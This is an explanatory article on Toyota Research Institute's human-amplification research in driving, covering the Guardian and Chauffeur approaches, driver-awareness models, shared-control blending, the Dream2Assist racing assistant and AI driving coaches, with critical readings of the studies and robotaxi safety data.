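# Toyota Research Institute's human-centered AI and human interactive driving research

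## Two research divisions and the principle of human amplification

Toyota Research Institute (TRI) is a company Toyota founded in 2015 to research artificial intelligence, automated driving, robotics and materials science. It has offices in Los Altos, California, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its chief executive is Gill Pratt, a former professor who is also Toyota's chief science officer. Two of TRI's divisions study how people work with intelligent machines. Human Interactive Driving (HID) studies how drivers and increasingly automated cars work together. Human-Centered AI (HCAI) develops tools that help people judge, decide and change their habits.

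Avinash Balachandran leads the Human Interactive Driving (HID) division. Toyota Research Institute's profile *Dr. Avinash Balachandran* describes his guiding belief as "human amplification, not human replacement". Before joining TRI, he worked on replacing human drivers as an early engineer in Uber's self-driving program, and he helped launch its first autonomous ride service, in Pittsburgh in 2016.

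Charlene Wu, a psychologist who built behavioral data science teams at Uber and Airbnb, leads HCAI. According to Toyota Research Institute's profile *Dr. Charlene Wu*, her teams combine behavioral science, machine learning and research on how people use computers. The division continues Machine Assisted Cognition, a program TRI launched in 2020. One of its departments aims to "understand, predict and enable carbon neutral behavior", according to Toyota Research Institute's job notice *Senior Manager, Human-Centered AI*.

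Both divisions appeal to human amplification, the principle that a machine should extend what a person can do and leave the person in charge. The principle is easier to apply to driving, because nearly every driver wants to avoid a crash, and a car that helps with that serves the driver's own aim. A tool that encourages low-carbon choices promotes an aim its user may not share, so it is less clear what leaving the user in charge would mean.

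### Levels of automation, handover and shared control

Driver assistance technology, such as anti-lock brakes, automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, helps a person who is still driving. For cars that do more of the driving, the industry uses a scale from the engineering body SAE International, and four of its levels are relevant here.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
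|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives itself in specified conditions | Stay in the driver's seat and take over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself under certain conditions, for example within one city | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing |

Level 2 systems such as Ford's BlueCruise are widely on sale, Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group that insurers fund.)

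Handover is the passing of control between car and driver. Researchers also call it takeover when the driver resumes control. Under shared control, the driver and car act on the same controls at the same time, so no handover is needed.

### The argument for amplification

TRI traces the principle to two sources. One is jidoka, usually translated as "automation with a human touch", which Toyota traces to its beginnings as a maker of automatic looms. In ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's account of a TRI open house (2023), Pratt tied jidoka to "upholding the dignity of human work". The loom is an ambiguous precedent, though. It stopped by itself when a thread broke, so one weaver could tend many machines. This amplified each weaver's work but also meant that a mill needed fewer weavers.

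The principle also draws on intelligence amplification, an idea that developed alongside artificial intelligence in the 1950s. In Urgent Communications' *AI still betting on perfect human-machine marriage*, TRI spokesman Nathan Kokes explained that people and machines should accomplish something better together than either could alone. This is a stronger claim than the one about dignity because it can turn out false. If a machine drives better alone than with a person, the claim fails for driving, even if people enjoy driving.

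Pratt made the case for cars in two speeches at CES, the technology show in Las Vegas. In the earlier one, transcribed in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES*, he asked how safe is safe enough. About 35,000 people had died on US highways the year before. If machines did all the driving and were twice as safe, 17,500 people would still die each year, and Pratt doubted that the public would accept that. He argued that people forgive human error but have historically shown "nearly zero-tolerance" for injury or death caused by a machine's flaws.

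Pratt also thought full autonomy was a long way off. No company was close to Level 5, and even Level 4 cars would take decades to become a significant part of the US fleet. In the meantime, people would keep driving and dying in crashes. The software that perceives the road and plans a path is basically the same whether the machine drives all the time or only in an emergency, so Toyota could put it into cars that people drive and save some of those lives sooner. By the later speech, Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*, he was calling this a moral obligation.

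In 2017, Pratt said the problem with selling Level 2 or Level 3 cars in the meantime was handover of control to the driver. At 65 miles per hour a car covers nearly 100 feet every second, so a Level 3 system that gives 15 seconds' warning to a driver who is reading or texting must detect a hazard about 1,500 feet ahead, and must never miss one. A Level 2 driver may get only a second or two, and has to catch whatever the system misses. People are bad at this kind of watching. Pratt cited Norman Mackworth's 1948 work, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and noticed fewer of them as time went on. Better automation may make the problem worse, because a driver who has gone many miles without a handover can come to trust the system too much.

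A statistic about driver error often accompanies the argument. The Robot Report's *Toyota Research Institute emphasizes safety of AI-assisted driving* (2023) attributes 94% of accidents to human drivers, citing a 2018 survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The data are older and support a narrower claim. NHTSA's investigators examined crashes between 2005 and 2007 and assigned each a "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. They assigned it to the driver in about 94% of cases. The agency cautioned that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault. The 94% can include a crash in which a driver saw a pedestrian too late on a badly lit road, even if better lighting might have prevented it.

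Even if drivers did cause nearly all crashes, that would be at least as good a reason to replace them as to help them, so the figure would not favor TRI's approach.

### Chauffeur, Guardian and the offer to the industry

Toyota uses the name Chauffeur for automation that replaces the driver, and Guardian for automation that leaves the person driving and steps in when a crash threatens. TRI worked on both from the start, but Pratt said in 2019 that most of the past year's effort had gone into Guardian. Guardian's main technique was envelope control, a form of shared control that lets the driver move the car freely within a safe range and nudges it back when it nears the edge. Guardian avoids the worst of the handover problem because the driver never stops driving, though a driver who counts on the car's help may still grow careless.

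The evidence Pratt offered in 2019 came from a three-car crash on Interstate 80 that a TRI test car had happened to record. Engineers built a simulation from the recording, used it to develop Guardian's responses, and then restaged the scene on a test track with a soft dummy vehicle. Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way. This is a reasonable way to develop a safety system, but avoiding a crash the engineers had already studied is only slight evidence that Guardian could avoid others.

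The speech ended with a promise that Toyota would build Guardian and offer it to the whole industry, under the slogan "Guardian for all". Toyota already planned to make Guardian standard on the e-Palette, its vehicle for ride services, so that an operator could choose any company's self-driving system and have Guardian as a redundant check. That December, Toyota still presented Guardian as a possible check on other companies' systems.

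It is unclear what became of the offer. When TRI showed its driving research to reporters in November 2023, The Robot Report described a simulator coach, a self-drifting Supra and research on "shared autonomy", but did not mention Guardian. Toyota (2026) also does not mention Guardian in its October announcement of a robotaxi that it will build for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless ride company, although Pratt had proposed Guardian as a second safeguard for that sort of vehicle. The work on shared control continued inside HID.

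### Robotaxis as a test of the argument

Pratt's 2017 forecast for robotaxis has held up well. He said that a number of manufacturers would probably run Level 4 vehicles in specific places within a decade, and that ride services might well bring them to market first. By September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California, it provided roughly 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state data discussed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

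These cars also crash less than people do. The best independent comparison is the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the government, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. So the researchers read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident. They counted doubtful cases as crashes, which works against Waymo.

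By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and absent in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

The study left out freeways and relied on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Its results can't be applied to other companies, which publish little or no mileage data. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo's own more recent figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, show 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark.

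The choice of benchmark is central for TRI. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average human driving record includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A good Guardian might help these drivers most, so a system could outperform the average driver without outperforming a driver who has Guardian.

A 2024 Waymo insurance study covering 25.3 million miles comes closer to the right comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes its results. Waymo's cars drew 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. Against the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These percentages imply that the newest cars drew only about 15% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general.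 Current driver assistance therefore seems to close little of the gap with Waymo's cars. Guardian was meant to do much more, but TRI would have to show that a person with Guardian can match a machine that already crashes about a third as often as the average driver.

The evidence for Pratt's claim about public tolerance is mixed. In its favor, Teoh and colleagues recall that two notorious crashes were enough to end whole programs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association made a similar complaint to Pratt's in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that people expect autonomous vehicles "to be flawless" while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

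Yet Waymo has kept growing despite incidents of its own, which shows a good deal more tolerance than "nearly zero". One of its cars struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries and prompting a federal investigation. Another, with no one inside, stalled in the way of fire crews heading to a fatal gas explosion in Dallas (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Crash statistics don't include harms of this second kind.

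### Toyota's robotaxis and TRI's reply

Toyota pursues automation as well as amplification. TRI lists an Automated Driving division alongside HID and HCAI. In February 2026, Toyota began mass production of robotaxis in Guangzhou with the Chinese firm Pony.ai, and Telematics Wire's *Toyota, Pony.ai begin mass production of bZ4X robotaxis for large-scale deployment* (2026) gives a target of more than 1,000 vehicles for the year. Under its October agreement with Waymo, which followed a preliminary one announced in April 2025 (Waymo, 2025), Toyota will build electric bZ4X cars at its Takaoka plant in Japan and fit Waymo's hardware there. Testing will start in Japan in 2027, with Britain and other markets to follow.

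Pratt always described two tracks, Guardian and Chauffeur, and a carmaker can pursue both without contradiction. Chauffeur can also carry people who are unable to drive at all, which Guardian cannot do. But because Toyota pursues both, "amplify, not replace" describes the work of some TRI divisions better than it describes Toyota.

TRI's best response to the robotaxi record is that its own approach can reach more people. In 2023, Balachandran told reporters about bringing the technology to "more people in more places and sooner". The IIHS data support the "more people in more places" part. In 2024, Waymo drove about 40 million driverless miles in the study's four areas, while people drove about 86 billion on the same kinds of road, or more than 2,000 miles for every Waymo mile. The ratio was even higher elsewhere in the country. If Waymo's fleet were five times its present size, people would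 still do almost all the driving, so any technology that makes them somewhat safer could prevent more deaths than a far safer robotaxi that few of them ever ride in.

The claim that Guardian would bring benefits sooner than Chauffeur is harder to credit. Pratt counted anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking as early forms of Guardian, and Toyota made automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all its US models. The fuller system he described in 2019 was meant to detect an impending crash and steer or accelerate to avoid it. Seven years later, Chauffeur is the one with a public service and a published safety record.

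The reply also concerns people who want to drive. Pratt told the 2019 audience that the most important benefit of automated driving was "the autonomy of people", and he promised that Guardian would make driving more fun as well as safer. Driving Sensei, a 2023 concept that pairs AI instruction with AI support at the wheel, reflects the same view. Crash statistics can measure the harm that comes from acting on a preference for driving, including harm to other road users, but they cannot show that the preference is wrong. Later developments could more easily weaken the argument from reach, because Toyota and Waymo are also exploring automation for personally owned cars.

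## Estimating the driver's state and sharing control of the car

A car that leaves its driver in charge has to detect when the driver needs help. For example, if a cyclist is approaching a junction from the right, a warning could prevent a crash if the driver hasn't seen the cyclist, but is a nuisance otherwise. To choose between staying silent, warning and acting, the car needs an estimate of driver state, which means the driver's attention, workload, impairment or intention at that moment. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centric Intelligent Driving*, point out that collaboration between car and driver shares many technical problems with full autonomy but also has some of its own. Estimating what the driver has noticed is one of these, since a robotaxi doesn't need to do this for its passengers.

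### What the driver has noticed

A camera can track a driver's eyes, but where the driver is looking at one instant is a poor guide to what they know. Someone who checked the mirror two seconds ago may still be well aware of the car behind. In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate "attended awareness", meaning the parts of a scene that a person has looked at recently and probably still knows about.

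A Toyota Research Institute model takes a few seconds of road video and a noisy record of where a person was looking. It produces two heat maps. One shows where the person is probably looking now, which helps correct errors in the eye tracker. The other estimates how aware the person is of each point in the scene.

The researchers built several assumptions about attention into the training. Awareness should be high where the person is looking and should follow objects as they move across the frame. It should also fade from M in one frame to about (1 − ε)M in the next, where ε is the small fraction forgotten between frames. Total awareness should stay roughly constant because people can attend to only a limited amount at once.

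Twenty-three licensed drivers watched road videos with their heads in a chin rest while a tracker recorded 24.5 hours of gaze. Their task was to watch the road as a safety driver watches a self-driving car. In about 30% of the recordings, the researchers made the task harder or changed it, for example by blurring the video or adding text to read. They could not directly measure what the subjects had noticed, so annotators watched about 54,000 ten-second clips with the subject's gaze marked and rated from 1 to 5 whether the subject was aware of a chosen spot.

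With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, MAAD's mean squared error was about 0.14, which means it was typically off by about one and a half steps on the five-point scale. A simpler method, which blurred each gaze point and moved it along with the scene, had errors of 0.36 to 0.46. That method is a weak baseline, because always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. If the five ratings were equally common, always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.125, slightly lower than MAAD's.

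Another problem is that the model depends heavily on the annotators' ratings; the error nearly doubled when the researchers left them out of training. The annotators were also guessing from gaze, but people can look straight at something without taking it in, and can notice things at the edge of their vision. MAAD therefore learns what an observer would infer about a driver, which may differ from what the driver noticed. Stopping the video and asking the subjects what was there would be a better test, as would using people who are actually driving.

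### Deciding whether to warn

Even a driver who has missed something may not respond well to a warning. Sumner, DeCastro and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Personalizing driver safety interfaces via driver cognitive factors inference*, using yellow traffic lights in a motion simulator, a car cabin on a moving platform. They recruited 39 drivers, half of them aged 18 to 22 and half over 65. Seven dropped out because of motion sickness, and technical faults ruled out five more, leaving 27.

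Each lap had eight traffic lights, four of which turned yellow as the car approached. After a practice lap and a baseline lap, the drivers drove four laps with warnings. The warning was either a set of stripes across the road or a yellow circle that seemed to float on the windshield. It appeared either 185 meters before the light or when the light changed. The drivers also filled out questionnaires and took reaction tests that measured impulsivity and inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a response.

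All four versions lowered average speed over the lap. At yellow lights, though, the effect depended on the driver's questionnaire score for positive urgency, a tendency to act rashly when in a good mood. The fitted model implies that warnings slowed drivers who scored below about 7 and sped up those who scored above it. The average score was 6.6, so the warnings may have backfired for many drivers.

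Asking every car buyer to take a psychological test would be impractical, so the team trained a neural network to infer these traits from driving. The network compresses recent driving into two numbers, and it learns to place drivers with similar test scores closer together on those numbers than drivers with different scores. A second model uses the two numbers to determine whether to show a warning. The researchers tested it on each driver after training it on the other 26.

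| Rule for showing the warning | Mean speed at yellow lights (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Never | 17.36 |
| At random | 15.69 |
| Always | 15.48 |
| Personalized | 15.10 |

Most of the benefit came from having warnings at all. Personalized warnings lowered speed by 0.59 m/s more than random ones, but the standard error of that difference was 1.58, so it could easily be chance. The model chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team evaluated the personalized system only on recordings, never live, by averaging the trials in which the driver happened to have received what the model would have chosen.

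The finding that warnings can backfire is more useful than the personalization, but the study should be repeated because it tested many traits on only 27 people. Two of its researchers later co-wrote *A Framework for Adapting In-Car Touchscreen Interfaces to Driver Behaviors* (2026), which applies personalization to the car's screen.

Experiments like this are slow and expensive. *HMIway-env*, by Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues, offers a cheaper way to try out warnings, using simulated drivers who get distracted. Toyota Research Institute's *HMIway-Env* (2022) lists the simulator as work of both HID and HCAI. The simulated car can only alert the driver, not take the controls. A distracted driver repeats the last action, and accepting an alert temporarily changes the driver's odds of distraction. In one set of runs, an attentive driver had a 40% chance of becoming distracted at each step.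 An accepted alert cut this to zero for a receptive driver but only to 30% for an unreceptive one. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards for good outcomes, to work out when to alert the driver.

The receptive driver was distracted far less, which follows almost directly from the assumptions. More surprisingly, it also followed other cars more closely, even though the researchers had made it more cautious. Its shortest time to collision with the car ahead was about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the unreceptive driver. Real drivers who relied on alerts might use up their safety margin in the same way, but the simulation can't show that they would, because it trains the driver and the alert system together.

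The team also asked 500 licensed US drivers to rate clips from the simulator. They generally rated more distracted drivers as less safe, but there were exceptions. One cautious driver with a 20% chance of distraction looked much riskier than the same driver with a 40% chance, apparently because of how it changed lanes.

### Why a passive driver takes over badly

In a Level 3 car, the driver must resume control on request. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) defines takeover time as the time between the request and the driver's first manual input. This is easy to measure but can mislead, since a driver may grab the wheel within a second and still swerve into the next lane. Researchers therefore also measure how well people take over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) combines reaction times with objective measures of takeover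 quality and the drivers' own ratings.

Drivers who have not been controlling the car often have trouble taking over again, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions*. While steering, drivers constantly see and feel how the car responds and correct for it, but they lose this feel when they are passive. They also have to rebuild situation awareness, which means perceiving what is on the road, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Drivers can have their hands on the wheel well before they have done this. The car is also most likely to need the driver to take over when the road has become difficult, so unprepared drivers have to handle demanding conditions.

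The foundation looked for behavioral and physiological signs of readiness in 32 people driving a simulator. It also tested a system that guides the driver's eyes toward likely hazards during a takeover.

TRI seems to have published few handover studies. MIT research it sponsored on how fast people react to road hazards found that older drivers may need more time to take the wheel in semiautonomous cars (Toyota Research Institute, *TRI Sponsors MIT Research into Human Response Time to Road Hazards*). Other parts of Toyota have studied handover more directly. Toyota describes a project in which researchers observed people using automated systems on their commutes and ran a controlled study at the University of Iowa to find typical takeover times. Toyota's Collaborative Safety Research Center in Michigan had put $85 million into 260 research programs over a decade, usually with universities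 (The Truth About Cars, *Toyota to Study Advanced Driving System Interactions*, 2022).

This gap makes sense if TRI aims to avoid handovers altogether, but it means TRI's case against them rests mostly on other people's evidence.

### Envelope control and the blending rule

Guardian was designed to act without a handover of control. In a 2019 speech published by Toyota Research Institute, Pratt described a test in which a vehicle pulls out from behind a row of parked cars too suddenly for any car to avoid it by braking in its lane. Guardian alerts the driver, steers into the next lane while it is briefly clear, then steers back to avoid another obstruction.

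Pratt compared Guardian's envelope control to the way modern fighter jets work. The pilot moves the stick, and a flight control system translates the pilot's intent into movements that keep the aircraft stable and within safe limits. Guardian is meant to treat the driver's commands in a similar way.

The analogy is imperfect because a jet's limits depend mostly on its own physics, such as its speed and its angle to the airflow, while a car's safe range also depends on everyone else on the road. That range can change the moment a pedestrian steps out, so envelope control in a car depends on how accurately the car perceives its surroundings. If the car mistakes a clear lane for a blocked one, it may nudge the driver away from the best way out.

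Pratt also said that on a slalom course a driver with Guardian never clips a cone, whatever the driver does with the controls. If that is true, Guardian overrides the driver when the car would otherwise hit a cone.

The simplest rule for combining two sets of commands is a weighted average:

output = α × machine + (1 − α) × driver

Here α is the machine's share of control, from 0 to 1. When α is 0.8, a 4° steering command from the machine and a 10° command from the driver produce 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2° of steering. A fixed α would be a poor fit for Guardian because it would weaken the driver's steering even on an empty road. Envelope control is more like keeping α near 0 in the middle of the safe range and raising it toward the edge.

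Averaging can also fail badly when there are two good options. Suppose the driver steers 10° left to avoid an obstacle ahead and the machine steers 10° right. With α at 0.5, the car goes straight into the obstacle, although either steering angle alone would have avoided it. To help, the machine needs an estimate of which way the driver means to go.

### Dream2Assist and the racing driver's objective

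*Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in racing. Its system, Dream2Assist, infers whether a driver wants to pass the car ahead or stay behind it and, in separate experiments, whether the driver prefers the left or right side of the other car. It then adjusts the steering, throttle and brakes to help.

The team first trained simulated drivers, rewarding each for one of these objectives and for finishing without a crash. It saved copies at different stages of training so that the assistant would train with both bad and good drivers. The assistant then trained alongside these copies and built a world model, a neural network that summarizes what has happened so far and predicts what will happen next. This model also predicts the driver's objective.

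Three things determined the assistant's reward:

- It gained by finishing, and lost by crashing or leaving the track.
- It lost more the larger its own adjustments were.
- It gained by reaching situations that an expert with the same inferred objective would value.

The penalty for large adjustments expresses human amplification mathematically, since it encourages the assistant to do no more than it needs to. The blending rule does less to protect the driver's control. Dream2Assist adds the two inputs and limits the sum to between −1 and 1. Because the assistant's input has the same range as the driver's, it can cancel or reverse what the driver asks for. If the driver steers 0.3 one way and the assistant steers 0.8 the other way, the car steers 0.5 in the assistant's direction. DeCastro and colleagues write that the driver remains in control at all times, but only the penalty discourages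 the assistant from taking over.

The tests used only simulated drivers, on two simulated stretches of Thunderhill Raceway in California: a 370-meter straight and a 960-meter section with sharp turns and hills, called the hairpin. The opponent's car replayed a real person's driving and didn't react to the simulated driver. The team compared Dream2Assist with Dreamer, a similar assistant that doesn't infer the driver's objective, and Dreamer-AIL, which learns by imitation. The table gives the average change in distance covered, in meters, when each assistant shared control with five imperfect drivers.

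| Section and objective | Dream2Assist | Dreamer | Dreamer-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairpin, pass | +71.8 | −11.3 | −28.9 |
| Hairpin, stay behind | +60.5 | −21.1 | −216.6 |
| Hairpin, left | +54.8 | +21.8 | −144.0 |
| Hairpin, right | +27.2 | +10.0 | −119.1 |
| Straight, pass | +6.0 | −0.7 | −116.6 |
| Straight, stay behind | +57.8 | −6.1 | −52.5 |
| Straight, left | +5.0 | +10.8 | −134.4 |
| Straight, right | −1.1 | −1.1 | −126.3 |

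Dream2Assist did best in all four hairpin tests, though the results varied a lot between drivers. On the straight, where there were fewer mistakes to make, its advantage mostly disappeared. Its effect on safety was also unclear, since collisions fell in three of the eight tests, rose in three and stayed the same in two. The drivers' scores on their own reward, which included their objective, improved in only four of the eight. So the evidence that Dream2Assist gets drivers farther is stronger than the evidence that it helps them do what they want.

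On the hairpin, nearly perfect drivers who wanted to pass made less progress and had more collisions with assistance than without it.

The assistant identified objectives very accurately in the situations it had trained on, but when the team switched a driver's objective partway through a race, accuracy fell sharply and took four to eight seconds to recover to about 90%. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 380 to 760 feet in that time. DeCastro and colleagues warn that the wrong kind of help makes the driver and assistant work against each other, and will probably cause a collision or a spin.

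Real drivers may often change their minds about which side to pass on. Before building the system, the team watched 48 people race in a simulator. They tried to pass in 89% of trials and succeeded in 70%, and nearly half of all trials included a collision, so the system had plenty of room to help. Only six of the 48 had a statistically clear preference for passing on one side. The rest may have picked a side as each chance came up. If so, sudden changes in preference would be a more realistic test than the fixed preferences in the main experiments.

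### Control at the limit of grip

After an assistant chooses the right path around an obstacle, it still has to keep the car on that path. In a hard swerve or on ice, the tires may start to slide, and the car then stops responding normally to the steering. Electronic stability control, now standard on new cars, brakes individual wheels to stop the slide. Researchers working on autonomous drifting try to control the car while it is sliding.

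In a drift, the rear tires slide while the driver steers against the turn and uses the throttle to hold the car's angle. An automated system can do this by using a mathematical model of the tires to predict where different combinations of steering and throttle would take the car over the next few moments. It applies the best combination and repeats the calculation many times a second. Balachandran and colleagues draw on research into automated drifting, including a 2019 Stanford dissertation by their co-author Jonathan Goh. TRI showed reporters a self-drifting Supra in 2023.

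If a car can handle a slide, shared control can use a wider range of maneuvers to avoid a crash. However, handling a slide is easier on a prepared track than on an icy highway with other traffic. TRI had a closed course built at Ottawa Lake, Michigan, for situations too dangerous to test on public roads. In 2019 it also introduced the P4, a test car based on the Lexus LS 500h, for work on both Guardian and Chauffeur.

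### Shared or traded control

The main objection to shared control is that two drivers may be worse than one. A driver who turns the wheel to ask for 10° of steering and gets 5.2° may think something is wrong with the car and turn harder, and the machine may then push back harder. If they crash, the car will have followed a path that neither would have taken alone, and it will be hard to say who was responsible. It is clearer who was driving under traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns.

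Under haptic shared control, the driver and the machine both apply torque to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel which way the machine is steering and resist it. Balachandran co-wrote a 2016 paper on using this kind of feedback to avoid obstacles. Traded control, in which the driver and the machine take turns driving, brings back the handover problem.

Joost de Winter, Bastiaan Petermeijer and David Abbink debated whether shared or traded control is better in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2023). One of them argued that haptic shared control could remedy well-known problems with automation, such as drivers losing track of what is happening. Another argued that traded control was the more promising way to make roads safer. They eventually agreed that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. This suggests letting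 the car drive on a quiet highway and sharing control in busier places. The implications are less clear for a race or an emergency swerve, the cases TRI has concentrated on.

Neither reply settles who is responsible. A recording of the driver's and the machine's inputs could show what each did, but not which input should have taken priority. Toyota Research Institute describes its goal as keeping drivers safe while preserving their original intent "to the extent possible", which implies that safety comes first when the two conflict. A driver may be grateful when the car overrules a bad decision, but if the car is wrong, the driver may be blamed for a crash they were trying to avoid.

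## Teaching people to drive better

With Driving Sensei, TRI wants the car to teach drivers as well as help them, since shared control can get a driver safely around a bend without improving the driver's skill. TRI unveiled the concept to reporters at Thunderhill Raceway in October 2023 (Toyota Research Institute, 2023). The reporters practiced countersteering, or turning the wheel in the direction the rear of the car is sliding, in a test vehicle on simulated ice. In a simulator, a spoken AI coach told them what to do as they drove, and a chatbot answered questions about how they had done. TRI models Driving Sensei on instructors who teach high-performance driving, meaning driving near the limit of tire grip, but also has everyday drivers in mind.

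Help from a machine can improve a driver's lap but may not make the person drive any better without it. If a machine corrects every steering mistake, the driver never finds out what those mistakes lead to. Over time, drivers may lose ability because they rely on the machine to do the task, which is called deskilling. To check whether a driver has learned anything, researchers use a retention test, in which they turn the help off and measure the driving again.

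### Assistance that fades

One answer is to take the help away gradually. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, tested this with haptic shared control. The team came from the University of Michigan and TRI. Its system combines three torques on the steering wheel:

- The machine's torque turns the wheel toward the angle the machine would choose.
- The road torque imitates the natural pull of the tires.
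- The counter torque opposes the driver's own effort and, at full strength, should cancel it.

An assistance level from 0 to 100 sets how much the driver and the machine each control the steering. At 100, the driver holds the wheel but should have no effect on it. The counter torque fades out as the level drops from 100 to 60, so the driver can increasingly influence the car. Below 60, the machine's torque weakens too, and below about 35 the machine has trouble getting the car around the track by itself. At 0, the driver feels only the road. The machine replans its path ten times a second from the car's current position, so it can still work when the driver steers off its preferred line.

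After each run, the driver gets a score from 0 to 100 for completing the lap, driving it fast and staying on the track. The pass mark is 90. Before smoothing, the rule for the next run is:

change in assistance = k × (90 − score)

Here k is 1.5 for scores of 90 or more and 0.8 for lower scores. A score of 95 therefore cuts assistance by 7.5 points, and a score of 60 raises it by 24. No single run can cut it by more than 15 points or raise it by more than 25.

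The system then averages the result with a preset declining schedule and keeps it between an upper and a lower limit, which also decline. After the twelfth run, for example, the formulas keep the next level between 35 and about 71, however well or badly the person drove. The driver's score affects how quickly the assistance fades, but the last two of the 25 training runs have none, even for someone who is struggling.

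Forty-eight people took part, in three groups of 16. Each person drove eight unassisted runs, 25 training runs and, after a ten-minute break, eight more unassisted runs.

| Help during training | Average score before | Average score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assistance | 39.2 | 63.4 | 24.2 |
| No assistance | 43.5 | 68.0 | 24.5 |
| Fading assistance | 49.6 | 86.8 | 37.2 |

The final scores overstate the benefit of fading because the fading group also started highest. It began 6 points ahead of the people who practiced alone and finished 19 ahead, so it gained about 13 points more than they did. The starting differences were not statistically significant, and chance can easily produce gaps of that size in groups this small. Other results also favored fading. Everyone in the fading group finished every lap of the final test, and the weaker drivers caught up with the stronger ones.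 The standard deviation of the drivers' average scores was 7.5, compared with about 22 in each of the other groups.

The full-assistance group poorly represents drivers who use ordinary driver assistance, because its members spent 25 runs holding a wheel that worked to cancel whatever they did. Surprisingly, they gained as much as the people who practiced alone, which suggests that feeling a machine steer well may teach something. The experiment also had no group whose assistance faded on a fixed schedule, so it can't show whether adjusting the assistance to each driver's score helped.

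The machine also controlled the throttle and brakes throughout and kept the car below about 62 miles per hour, so drivers learned to steer but did not practice judging how fast to enter a corner. They were tested ten minutes after training, so the results are weak evidence of what they would remember a month later.

People can learn to drive better even with constant help. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, describes an experiment at a Japanese university in which 18 people who rarely drove practiced reverse parking in a simulator. Six had no help, six had a guiding torque on the wheel, and six had one twice as strong. The level of help stayed the same for ten attempts. When the help stopped, both assisted groups parked more accurately than they had at first. Only the group with the stronger torque was still significantly better when drivers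 chose their own starting point, which is closer to real parking.

Each group had only six people, and the parking space never changed. Still, Wada's result and the Michigan one are consistent if learning depends on whether the driver still has work to do. Wada's system pushed the wheel toward a good angle but was not designed to cancel the driver's effort.

### Choosing what to practice

A fading scheme controls how much help a driver gets, but it does not identify what the driver should work on. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Stanford, TRI and other institutions, approaches this problem with a method called Z-COACH. The method is based on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the skills that a learner can perform with help but not yet alone.

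Z-COACH compares a person's driving with and without help. It first divides an expert's lap into sections and estimates how relevant each skill is to each section, using a real coach's comments to keep the skills recognizable to people. Then it gives each skill a value:

value of skill = sum over sections of relevance × (score with help − score without help)

Suppose help raises a driver's score by 10 points where steering matters and by 2 points where braking matters. Z-COACH would recommend practicing steering, even if the driver is worse at braking, because the driver seems more ready to improve at steering.

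Z-COACH uses the weighted-average blending rule with the machine's share at 0.8, so the machine does most of the driving on assisted laps. The difference between the assisted and unassisted scores might therefore show only how badly the person drives alone. To check the diagnosis, the researchers had a professional coach watch videos of the first 20 participants and rank what each should practice first. For the participants who had received strong help, Z-COACH agreed with the coach more than 90% of the time. Agreement fell significantly when the researchers replaced the assisted score with a constant, so the assisted laps did add information. However, the coach put braking first for only two people, so agreeing with the coach was mostly a matter of choosing between steering and throttle.

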